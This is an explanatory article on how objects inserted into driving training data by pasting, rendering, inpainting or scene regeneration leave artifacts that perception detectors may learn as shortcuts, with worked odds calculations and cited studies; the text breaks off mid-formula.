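# Shortcut learning from synthetic objects inserted into driving training data

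## Why objects are inserted into driving data, and what a shortcut is

Developers enlarge the training data for automated vehicles' perception software by adding objects, with matching labels, to recorded road scenes. They do this mainly for things that cameras seldom record on ordinary drives, such as a person in a wheelchair, a deer or a mattress on the motorway. Suppose a developer has 100 images of real wheelchair users and adds 900 images with inserted ones. After training, the detector finds nine in ten wheelchair users in held-out images with the same mix of real and inserted users. A detector that had learned what wheelchair users look like could achieve that score, but so could one that had learned only the faint seam or wrong lighting around the inserted ones. The score therefore doesn't show which of these the detector learned, or whether it will work on real streets, where no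 objects are inserted.

An inserted object is the added object together with its label, whether the developer pasted in a cut-out photograph, rendered a 3D model or used a generative model to paint it in. For example, *ReactBench-AD* (2026) renders 3D models of pedestrians and cars, with shadows, into real driving scenes, though it is a test benchmark and not a training set. An insertion artifact is a measurable trace of the insertion process that a real object in the same place would not have. Object features are the properties that real and inserted objects of a class share, such as shape, parts and surface.

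Two fractions describe how closely artifacts and labels coincide. The inserted share is the fraction of a class's training examples that developers inserted, which is 0.9 for the wheelchair users above. The background artifact rate is the fraction of regions labelled background that carry insertion artifacts. This rate stays near zero if developers edit an image only where they add an object.

### Detection, training and measurement

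A perception component turns sensor readings into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, which the planning software uses to steer and brake. Object detection draws a box around each object in a camera image and attaches a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pavement, vehicle or person, to every pixel. 3D detection places the boxes in space, in metres from the vehicle, using cameras, LiDAR (a laser scanner that records distances as a cloud of points) or both. A network with a fixed list of classes has no label for an unlisted object such as a fallen ladder, so some developers add a component that flags anything unfamiliar. One way to build this component is outlier exposure, in which developers train the network on examples labelled as unknown, often objects pasted into the images.

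These networks learn from scenes in which people have marked the objects. For each image x the training procedure compares the network's output f(x) with the label y and computes a loss l, which grows with the error. It then adjusts the network's parameters to bring down the average loss over all n examples. In the notation of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), training largely minimises

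(1/n) · Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers use it to estimate the expected loss over all the scenes the vehicle might meet, which they can't compute because they don't have all those scenes. The estimate is good only if the training scenes resemble the scenes the vehicle later meets. The formula has no terms for wheels, seats or people, so a detector can learn to use any property of the image that lowers the average. The average also covers many background regions, where the correct output is "no object".

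To score a detector, testers run it on labelled scenes that it did not train on and match its boxes to the labelled objects. Recall is the fraction of objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the fraction of its detections that are correct. If the test scenes contain 50 wheelchair users and the detector reports 40, of which 30 are right, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Lowering the confidence threshold at which a detection counts usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this threshold varies, and mAP is the mean of AP over classes.

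Some benchmarks count a prediction as a match when its box overlaps the labelled box by a certain amount. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the driving dataset of the same name, instead requires the centres of the two boxes to lie close together on the ground. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) lists the official distance thresholds as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the final figure is an average over all four. The protocol also ignores the parts of the precision-recall curve where either value falls below 10%, and a class scores zero if its recall and precision never exceed 10% at the same point. For safety questions, recall is often easier to interpret than AP, because AP combines the wheelchair users a detector missed with its false detections of them.

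### Why rare objects lead developers to insertion

The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with labels for 23 types of object, but the benchmark built on it scores only ten broad categories. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes this and argues for adding classes such as strollers and wheelchairs, even with few samples, because these road users cannot easily get out of a vehicle's way. According to *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), the benchmark leaves out strollers and debris and puts children and police officers into one "pedestrian" class with adults. Adults therefore dominate the pedestrian score, which hides failures on the other groups. *SalienDet* (2023), a study of detecting unknown objects, dropped the animal class because the data held so few animals.

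When researchers do score the rare classes, detectors perform much worse on them. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) compared several detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR. One, CMT, reached an AP of 76.3 for motorcycles and 66.7 for bicycles, but only 4.6 for debris and 0.9 for strollers. The paper's own method raised the AP for strollers to 45.4, but for debris only to 11.4. The gap between classes matters more here than the 2023 scores themselves.

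Wheelchair users are an especially hard case. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) observe in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and that the occupant or a bag may cover the parts that would identify them. A hundred examples cannot cover much of that range. Their dataset has 467 images, all for evaluation. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people with mobility aids, finds that several widely used driving datasets do not separate such people from other pedestrians. One reason, according to *WheelPose* (2024), is that disabled people have trouble taking part in data collection procedures. Its remedy is synthetic images of wheelchair users, though these are for software that estimates body posture, not for driving.

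A driving developer could also record more kilometres, but most of the new footage will show more cars and more adults on foot. Staging scenes with volunteers is slow, and some of the scenes that matter most are too dangerous to stage. Insertion avoids both problems, and labelling the object takes almost no work because the developer already knows where it was placed.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. It classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three.

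In their toy example, a small network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes. At least three rules fitted the original images, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels and one on location. Testing on more images with the same layout, however many, could not have distinguished between these rules.

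For inserted objects, it is easier to define a shortcut as a single cue than as a whole rule. A shortcut is then a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the detector is used. A seam around 900 of 1,000 wheelchair users in the training data fits this definition, because it predicts the label there but real wheelchair users have no seam. A given detector may or may not rely on the seam.

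*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers that both scored very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher-vector model, from an older family of methods. For individual decisions, the researchers computed a heatmap of the pixels that had contributed. On horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source.

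They then cut the tag out of the pictures, and the Fisher-vector model's evidence for "horse" dropped sharply, while the network's output hardly changed. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Both models had scored well on the same benchmark, but only one relied on the tag, so the presence of a shortcut in a dataset does not prove that a particular model uses it. However, the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders. This padding is closer to an insertion artifact than the tag is, because it is a trace of how someone processed the picture.

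A shortcut can improve the test score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems and varied how common pneumonia was at each, keeping the overall rate constant. When the two rates differed widely, the network did better on new scans from the same two systems than when the rates were equal, but it did not improve on scans from a third system. A network could also identify the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from each of the two systems. Inserting objects creates a similar imbalance within a single image, because edited and untouched regions act as two sources and the label "wheelchair user" is far more common in the edited regions.

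The usual example in driving is an anecdote from *Dive into Deep Learning* about an unnamed company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but was useless in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned that texture. The story explains the mechanism, but without a named company or data to check, it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It also concerns fully rendered images, whereas an inserted object brings its artifacts into an otherwise real image.

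### Three explanations for poor results on real objects

Suppose the wheelchair detector misses many real wheelchair users on the road. An artifact shortcut would explain this, because the detector would be relying on traces of insertion that images of real wheelchair users don't contain.

A domain gap would also explain a poor score on real data. This is a loss of accuracy that occurs because training and real data look different, whether or not the detector learned a shortcut. In the textbook's example, a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs may do badly on cartoons even though the photographs contained no false cue. Similarly, a detector may have learned the shape and surface of rendered wheelchairs well and still fail on scratched, overloaded real ones. *Robust Roadside Perception* (2023), which deals with cameras mounted beside the road, notes that networks trained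 on synthesised data often perform poorly in the real world. That observation fits a domain gap and a shortcut equally well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the known gap between simulation and reality in robotics can be a result of shortcuts, because the system adapts to details of the simulator. That is their interpretation, and a poor score on real data cannot confirm it.

The remaining candidate is a missing context cue. A context cue is information from an object's surroundings, such as the road below a car. For example, a half-hidden wheelchair user is easier to recognise at a crossing than in the middle of a hedge. If developers insert their 900 wheelchair users in arbitrary places, the surroundings no longer help to predict the label. The detector may then never learn to use surroundings to recognise real users who appear too small or too dark in the image to identify by appearance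 alone.

Context can also mislead a classifier. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that judges small patches of a driving image separately, and found that it treated patches showing kerbs and rubbish bins as strong evidence for "car". They define a shortcut as any correlation without a semantic connection to the task. Another definition counts a cue as a shortcut only if it stops working in use, so a kerb would be a shortcut only on roads where kerbs and cars no longer go together. The second definition suits a safety question better, because that question is whether the detector will fail.

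The three causes can act together, and a drop in recall looks the same whichever of them produced it. Two kinds of edited image help to separate them. To make an artifact-only edit, which serves as a control, the developer runs the insertion process but leaves no object behind. To make a re-inserted real object, the developer cuts out a real object and puts it back in the same place by the same process, which adds only artifacts. If the cause is an artifact shortcut, the detector should report objects in artifact-only edits and find re-inserted real objects more often than untouched ones. If the cause is a domain gap, neither edit should increase detections in this way, but training objects that look more like real ones should raise recall. If the cause is a missing context cue, recall should rise when developers move the same training objects, artifacts included, to places where such objects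 normally occur.

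## What each insertion method leaves in the data

The artifacts a detector could learn depend on how developers insert the objects. The 900 wheelchair users in the earlier example could come from photographs, 3D models, an image generator or a reconstruction of the street. Some of these methods change only the pixels of the object and its shadow, while others change the whole picture. An artifact that covers the whole picture doesn't show where the object is.

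### Cutting and pasting from photographs

The developer starts with a photograph of a wheelchair user and a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the person and the chair. Software cuts out those pixels, resizes them for the chosen place and blends them into the road image. In alpha blending, every new pixel is a weighted average:

new pixel = α · cut-out pixel + (1 − α) · road pixel

The weight α is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it, with values in between along the edge to soften the seam. The mask determines the label box.

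Many of the visible flaws in pasted objects come from the mask. *RareCrafter* (2026), which is mainly about inpainting, used pasting for comparison, taking suitcases, strollers and motorcycles from LVIS, a large set of photographs with object masks. The raw masks had holes and loose fragments, so the researchers repaired them and dropped objects that were very small or needed too much resizing. A cut-out also lacks any part of the object that was hidden in the source photograph. If a parked car covered a wheelchair's wheels, the pasted wheelchair has no wheels, even when nothing in the new scene would hide them.

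Other artifacts arise because the cut-out comes from a photograph taken with a different camera under different light. The sun may shine on the wheelchair user from the left and on the street from the right, and the cut-out casts no shadow on the road unless the developer adds one. A photograph taken at standing eye level also shows the seat from a steeper angle than a camera mounted low on a car would.

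Resizing a cut-out changes its sharpness and noise. If the software halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, and the noise in those pixels is independent, the standard deviation of the noise falls by half. The wheelchair user then has less noise than the road around them. Enlarging a cut-out blurs it. Pasting also repeats objects. A developer who has 50 cut-outs and needs 900 examples must use each one 18 times on average.

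### Rendering a 3D model into the scene

A developer who inserts a 3D model can compute its perspective, size and lighting to match the scene. *ReactBench-AD* documents every step of a pipeline that does this. The pipeline places objects in the recording vehicle's path in scenes from two driving datasets, NAVSIM and PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles.

To place an object, the software first estimates the road surface. It takes the LiDAR points within 4 metres of the chosen spot, favours the lowest ones and fits a plane to them. Among other conditions, at least 80 points must lie within 12 centimetres of the plane. The object stands on this plane and tilts by at most 2 degrees, so a noisy fit can't make a pedestrian lean visibly. In the NAVSIM scenes, the software estimates the ground under an inserted car once and reuses that estimate for all four frames, because separate estimates would make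 the car jitter.

Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the object, and the software warps the result to match each camera's lens. The only light is an environment light, which reaches the object from its surroundings. The light's colour comes from the sky in the camera images, and its strength comes from the median brightness of those images. This light also produces a contact shadow, the dark patch under feet or tyres.

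The method leaves out direct sunlight and directional shadows. This should matter little under an overcast sky, but on a sunny afternoon the inserted pedestrians lack the bright side and long shadow that real ones have.

The next step hides the parts of the object that stand behind something. A neural network estimates the relative depth of every pixel, and LiDAR points convert these estimates to metres. A pixel of the object at distance d counts as hidden if the scene at that pixel is closer than

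d − max(0.55 m, 0.045 · d)

The margin allows for errors in the estimated depth. At 20 metres it is 0.9 metres, so the software would draw a pedestrian over a bollard half a metre in front of them. To avoid hiding objects by mistake, the software also checks for LiDAR points that confirm a closer obstacle. The researchers checked 100 random views from the second dataset by hand and found no occlusion errors, so the error rate for such views is below 3% with 95% confidence.

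The software then matches the object's appearance to the camera image. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.55 pixels softens the render, which would otherwise look too crisp. The software adds Gaussian noise, estimating its strength from the surrounding image but capping it at 1.5 intensity levels. It moves white balance, highlights and saturation towards those of a ring of pixels around the object. Finally, PCT-Net, a neural network for colour harmonisation, adjusts the object's colours but not its shadow. An automatic check confirms that the image has changed only where the object and its shadow are.

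These steps reduce the artifacts but don't remove them all. Real sensor noise varies with brightness, and image compression alters it further, but the added noise is equally strong across the whole object. In a dark, grainy scene, the cap may leave the object with too little noise. Very small objects in the second dataset aren't harmonised, so how well an object's colour matches the scene depends partly on its distance.

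The benchmark also uses only 42 human models and seven car models. Its NAVSIM part has 3,228 scenes, so each car model appears in about 460 of them. A network trained on such images could learn to recognise those seven cars.

An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, which shows that they are recognisable as people and cars. They could still contain artifacts that this test would miss, because the detector was trained on other images and would not have learned to respond to traces of this pipeline.

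The strict limit on changed pixels is useful in a benchmark because any change in a driving model's output must come from the object or its shadow. In training data it has a drawback, because every remaining artifact apart from the shadow coincides with an object. For its training experiment, *ReactBench-AD* added objects outside the vehicle's path so that artifacts alone would not signal a need to brake.

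### Inpainting and instruction-based editing

Inpainting fills a marked area of an image with new content that fits a text description, such as "a stroller". Current systems often use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. To save computation, many of them work on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and decodes the finished latent into pixels.

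*Order within Chaos* (2026), a study of how to locate manipulated areas in images, describes the steps. The software shrinks the mask to the size of the latent and encodes the image, which loses some fine detail. It then denoises the latent in steps, resetting the unmasked part to the original image's latent at each one. Finally, the decoder generates every pixel from the latent, so pixels outside the mask can change even though the latent there was reset.

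*RareCrafter* applies inpainting to road scenes. Its software finds free road or pavement, estimates the depth there and picks a box size from those of real objects at a similar depth. It then crops the image around the box and resizes the crop to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and an inpainting model from the FLUX family fills the box. A language model writes varied descriptions of the object, such as "jogging stroller" and "double stroller". Two automatic filters reject images in which the object is missing or misplaced, and the software tries up to ten times per image.

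Several artifacts form at the border of the mask. According to *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025), the latent mask can't be finer than one eighth of the image resolution. In the FLUX autoencoder, a single latent position also influences a field of 536 pixels in the decoded image, strongly near the centre and weakly further out, so an edit doesn't stop exactly at the mask.

The coarse mask can also let the outline of the old content leak into the new. *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026) shows this with the edge of a T-shirt in a video. Widening the mask avoids the leak but slightly alters the surroundings. Colours can also change abruptly at the border. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) attributes this to blending in latent space, because the autoencoder was not trained on blended latents. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) proposes a decoder that also receives the untouched pixels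 and matches colours to them.

The autoencoder also leaves a trace far from the mask. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) measured this trace on 30,000 inpainted images, including 12,041 from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Unedited regions had a different frequency spectrum from the originals, meaning a different balance of fine and coarse detail. Encoding and decoding the images without generating anything reproduced 97.3% of this difference, and the denoising steps added 1.6%.

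Their explanation is that the autoencoder has no room for noise. Suppose an image x is the sum of a scene s and sensor noise n, and the latent z stores the scene but almost nothing of the noise. A decoder trained to minimise the squared error will then output approximately the average of all images that fit the latent:

E[x | z] ≈ s + E[n] = s

The noise averages out to zero, so the decoded image is smoother than the photograph. This argument assumes that the latent is nearly independent of the noise, which Nebioglu and colleagues describe as an empirical assumption, not a guarantee. The measurements agree with the argument, as does a result in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026), where another model's autoencoder removed roughly 37% (about 0.2 dex) of the high-frequency power from real images.

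Many editing tools can copy the original pixels back outside the mask. The trace then remains only inside the mask and marks the object's location. If the developer keeps the whole decoded image instead, the trace covers the full picture, and a detector could at most learn from it that such pictures contain an inserted object somewhere.

However, the local trace seems harder to detect. One classifier trained to recognise AI-generated images correctly classified 94.2% of images when the trace covered the whole picture, but only 55.4% after Nebioglu and colleagues restored the background, compared with 50% for guessing. Such classifiers judge a whole image at once, and the edited area was usually small (median about 4% of the image). Object detectors judge regions separately, so the result may not apply to them.

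In instruction-based editing, the developer describes the change in words and may also mark the spot, but doesn't need a precise mask. The model then returns a new version of the picture. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four current editors on images from fixed roadside cameras at two sites. Each editor attempted 30 insertion cases and 30 removal cases, twice each.

| Editor | Insertion succeeded | Inserted object fits the lane | Removal succeeded | Change outside the edited area (LPIPS) |
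|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 0.052 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 71.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 0.061 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 68.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 0.068 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 58.3% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 0.081 |

An insertion counted as successful if the object was in the requested region and looked like part of the scene. Between 23% and 42% of attempts failed, including any in which the editor returned no usable image. The second column covers position, heading, scale, perspective and contact with the road. The editors differed more in location, scale and illumination at night. With 60 attempts per editor, a difference of a few percentage points between editors next to each other in the table means little. The published examples show ordinary vehicles, so the rates for wheelchair users filmed from a moving car may be quite different.

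LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing features that a trained network computes from them, and it is zero for identical images. Li and colleagues conclude from the low LPIPS values that most failures are local and that the editors don't corrupt the rest of the image. This conclusion is reasonable for visible damage, but Nebioglu and colleagues point out that perceptual measures of this type don't capture sensor noise, so a low value doesn't rule out the autoencoder's trace.

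### Reconstructed scenes and regenerated frames

A developer can also build a 3D model of the street from the recorded frames. The model can be a neural radiance field, which is a network that gives the colour and density of every point in space, or it can use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of small coloured blobs. The developer places the object in the model and renders the frames of all cameras again. Because the object and the street share one 3D space, this prevents most errors in perspective, occlusion and agreement between cameras.

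Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, name two weaknesses of this approach. The recording vehicle sees each place from only a few positions, so the reconstruction has defects and gaps. Many reconstructions also don't model the light separately, so the object doesn't match its background.

Dream4Drive regenerates the camera frames with the object in them. For each camera, it maps the background's depth, surface directions and edges, leaving out the area the object will cover, and renders a 3D model of the object from the same viewpoint. A diffusion model trained on driving video uses these maps, the rendered object and its mask to generate the frames for all cameras together, with a mechanism that keeps the views consistent. The diffusion model can add shadows and reflections that a simple projection of the 3D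 model lacks.

The 3D models can leave a trace. Zeng and colleagues found that objects from Trellis, a general 3D generator, didn't fully match the style of driving footage, so they built their own models from driving images. They cut out an object, generated more views of it and turned these into a 3D shape.

Both approaches change every pixel, so object and background carry similar traces, and the background artifact rate within an edited frame is close to one. The traces are therefore less useful for locating the object. They may still distinguish edited frames from recorded ones, and if every edited frame contains an inserted bus, a model could use them to predict that a bus is present. Redrawing can also alter objects that are already labeled, such as a distant pedestrian or a traffic sign.

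### Artifacts in the labels

Insertion affects the label boxes as well as the pixels. In *RareCrafter*, the inpainted area is also the label box, so the box ends exactly where the edit ends. An annotator who labels a real stroller draws the box close around it, and the image has no edit border at the box's edge. A detector trained on the inserted strollers could learn to place its boxes at the border of the edit.

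The researchers had enlarged the boxes because the model often painted plausible background and no object in small ones. Without enlargement, 71% of the images passed the first filter, which compares the content of the box with the name of the class. Only 58% of those passed the second, which checks whether a separate detector finds the object in the right place. With enlargement, 98% passed the first filter and 97% of those passed the second. Without enlargement, a developer who used only the first filter would therefore have trained on many boxes labelled "stroller" that contained only road.

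In *Multi-Grid Redundant Bounding Box Annotation for Accurate Object Detection*, Tesema and Bourennane (2022) cut objects from photographs with 10 to 15 extra pixels on every side, so that the edge of the box would not coincide with the seam around the pasted patch. But the seam then lies at a nearly constant distance outside the box, and a detector could learn that distance too. Varying the margin much more widely would make the seam less useful for locating the box.

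Generative models sometimes add objects that nobody requested. In *RareCrafter*'s tests, one inpainting model put an extra person next to a stroller. If the developer labels only the stroller, training treats the person as background. An object inserted close to the camera can also cover a car whose label remains in place, which leaves a label for a car that is no longer visible.

### What people see and what a network receives

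The table below lists the artifacts by method. Its last column is a judgement about someone who sees a single image without the original for comparison.

| Method | Artifacts | Would a person see them? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and pasting | Seams and ragged edges; wrong light, missing shadow; wrong scale or viewpoint; missing parts; different sharpness and noise; repeated cut-outs; disagreement between cameras or frames if the developer edits each image separately | Usually, except for small differences in sharpness and noise. Repetition shows only across many images |
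| Rendering | No sunlight or cast shadow in *ReactBench-AD*; simplified noise; errors near closely spaced objects; repeated 3D models | Missing shadows on sunny days, on a careful look. The noise hardly ever |
| Inpainting | Colour jumps and leaked outlines at the mask; wrong scale; missing objects; less fine noise, inside the mask or everywhere | Missing objects and strong colour jumps, yes. The change in noise barely |
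| Instruction-based editing | Wrong position, heading, size or light; small changes elsewhere | Gross errors, yes. Changes elsewhere mostly not |
| Reconstructed scene | Defects and gaps where views are sparse; object lit differently from the street | Often |
| Regenerated frame | Mismatched style of the 3D model; altered small details; less fine noise everywhere | Sometimes the style. The rest mostly not |

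Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people to tell real images from inpainted ones. The participants were right 63.8% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 56.2% when the researchers restored the original background. People evidently noticed something in the background, but far less than the classifier did. The classifier reached 94.2% with the inpainting noise present and lost nearly all of its advantage without it.

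The gap arises because people see a surface and its colour but overlook differences of one or two brightness levels between neighbouring pixels. A network receives the brightness of every pixel as a number, and its first layers can compute these differences across the whole image.

Alpha blending provides an example. Suppose the cut-out and the road both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels. Where α is one half, the standard deviation of the blended noise is

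√(0.5² · 2² + 0.5² · 2²) ≈ 1.4 levels

Blending reduces the noise in the soft edge around a wheelchair user by 29%, which nobody would see. A computer can detect the reduction if the edge covers 1,000 pixels of plain surface, because it can then estimate the noise to within about 2%. The estimate is harder on gravel or leaves, where the texture also varies from pixel to pixel.

Many detectors shrink the image first, so some traces of insertion never reach the network. The detector used to check the objects in *ReactBench-AD*, for example, takes an input of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so it can erase much of the difference in fine noise, but a missing shadow or a wrong colour remains. The traces a detector can use therefore depend on its input size as well as on the insertion method.

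## Why a network would learn the artifacts

Whether a network uses the insertion artifacts that reach it depends on how well they predict the label and how easily it can learn them compared with the object itself. The inserted share and the background artifact rate determine how well the artifacts predict the label.

### The odds for an ideal classifier

Let p be the inserted share of a class and r the background artifact rate. A classifier looks at one region of an image and has two kinds of evidence: object evidence o, such as wheels and a seated person, and artifact evidence a, which is either present or absent. If the two are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives

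odds(object | o, a) = prior odds · P(o | object) / P(o | background) · P(a | object) / P(a | background)

The odds are the probability of "object" divided by the probability of "background", so odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% probability of "object". Assume also that every inserted object carries an artifact the classifier can detect, and that no real object does. Detecting an artifact then multiplies the odds by p/r, and detecting none multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − r).

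In the wheelchair example, again with invented numbers, the inserted share is 0.9. If one background region in 1,000 carries an artifact, r is 0.001, and the factors are 900 with an artifact and about 0.10 without one. Suppose a real, half-hidden wheelchair user's appearance alone would justify odds of 4 to 1. Without an artifact, the odds drop to 0.4 to 1, or 29%, and a detector with a threshold of 50% misses this person. A patch of road with odds of 1 to 1,000 rises to 0.9 to 1, or 47%, if it carries an artifact.

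| Inserted share p | Background artifact rate r | Factor if an artifact is present | Factor if none is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.99 |

False alarms and misses need different remedies. False alarms arise because artifacts are so rare in the background. A moderate number of edits without objects makes them less rare, and raising r to 0.1 cuts the factor from 900 to 9. The same change barely helps the real wheelchair user, whose factor moves from 0.10 to 0.11. Misses arise because most of the background lacks artifacts but few training objects do. Even at r = 0.8, the odds for the real user are still halved, and only r = p brings both factors to 1. The alternative is to lower p, which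 requires more real wheelchair users in the training data.

On the road, missed objects matter more than false alarms. Camera images there contain no insertion artifacts, so the network raises a false alarm only when something resembles one, perhaps the edge of a poster or a compression fault.

Common classes are less vulnerable to this shortcut. If developers inserted 1% of the cars, the lack of an artifact would lower the odds that a real car is classified as "car" by less than 1%. The presence of an artifact would still raise those odds tenfold, but it helps with only one car in a hundred, so learning it would reduce the training loss only slightly.

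A detector with several classes also has to tell wheelchair users from other pedestrians. If 1% of the other pedestrians are inserted, the absence of an artifact multiplies the odds of "wheelchair user" against "pedestrian" by 0.1/0.99, again about 0.10. The detector may then classify a real wheelchair user as a pedestrian, which is usually less dangerous than missing the person entirely.

The tenfold reduction is relative to a classifier that ignores artifacts. Adding 900 inserted users to 100 real ones also makes the class ten times as common in training. This raises the prior odds tenfold, which cancels the factor of 0.10. The ideal classifier therefore gives a real wheelchair user about the same odds as if it had trained on the 100 real examples alone, so the shortcut removes the benefit of the inserted objects but does no further harm. A real network can do better or worse, because the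 inserted objects also affect which object features it learns.

### Where real networks depart from the calculation

An object may provide enough evidence on its own that the tenfold reduction in odds doesn't change the result. If the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favor of a wheelchair user being present in full view, they are still 1,000 to 1 after the reduction. The reduction harms detection of people who are distant, dark or partly hidden, because the evidence for them is weaker.

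The network may also fail to detect many of the artifacts, for example because it shrinks the image first. If it detects them on only half of the inserted objects, the effective p is 0.45 and the factor for a real user rises from 0.10 to 0.55. The independence assumption is also not quite right, because a missing shadow is easier to detect under a large object in sunshine than under a small one in the rain. The factor therefore differs from object to object.

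The 100 real examples may have more influence than their number suggests. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it add little training signal, so the minority that contradicts it can dominate training. Suppose the wheelchair detector relies on artifacts and assigns a probability of 99% to inserted users and 10% to real ones. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the 900 inserted users contribute about 9 to the total loss and the 100 real ones about 230, or 96%. The network can then reduce its loss mainly by improving on the real users. It could do this by learning what wheelchairs look like, but with only 100 images it could also memorise them.

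### Which of two cues a network picks

In a set with equal numbers of wheelchair users and background regions, the rule "artifact means object" is right for 90% of the users and 99.9% of the background, or about 95% overall. Object features could in principle do better, but experiments on artificial data show that training doesn't always settle on them.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which each example was a list of numbers. A single threshold on one number predicted the label, but noise limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the other numbers predicted the label perfectly but required a more complicated rule, because the two classes alternated across seven bands of its values. Small networks trained without the noisy number reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it reached only 94% to 95%, and their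 accuracy fell to 50% when its values were shuffled among the test examples, which showed that they had relied on the simpler rule and ignored all the perfect predictors.

The researchers found the same preference in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Both halves predicted the label, and one network classified the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy, but the networks trained on the joined images relied entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports, however, that the top-ranked features of networks trained on this task attend to the photograph. A network may therefore have learned something about the object even if its decisions don't depend on the object.

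Simplicity is one reason a cue is easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). They measured how much more a network relied on the more available cue than a statistically optimal classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one example the excess was 0.53. When the more available cue had a predictivity of 0.85 and the other cue 0.9, the excess was larger in deeper networks.

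Their theory gives a rule for a simplified two-layer network with the common ReLU activation. If aᵢ is the availability of cue i and μᵢ a number that grows with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁ · μ₁ > a₂ · μ₂

Predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 correspond to μ of about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network relies more on the less predictive cue once that cue is about 24% more available. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth-order term, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size. The bias disappears in a purely linear network.

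Size in the image is one form of availability. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and it recognised waterbirds on land and land birds on water better when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed colour from the background.

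By this measure, a network should learn wrong colour across a whole figure more readily than a thin seam around a distant wheelchair user. Two other studies are consistent with this. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that early in training, networks learn the features that vary most across the raw data, such as colour or background. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks classifying textures learn from a few coarse brightness patterns, although fine detail predicts the label better. Errors in light and colour should therefore be easier to learn than the absence of fine noise in inpainted regions. Nebioglu and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn this cue when its only task is to recognise generated images, but an object detector can also learn from wheels and people.

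### How the amount of data changes the choice

More training data can move a network from one cue to another. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule is

L + N · D

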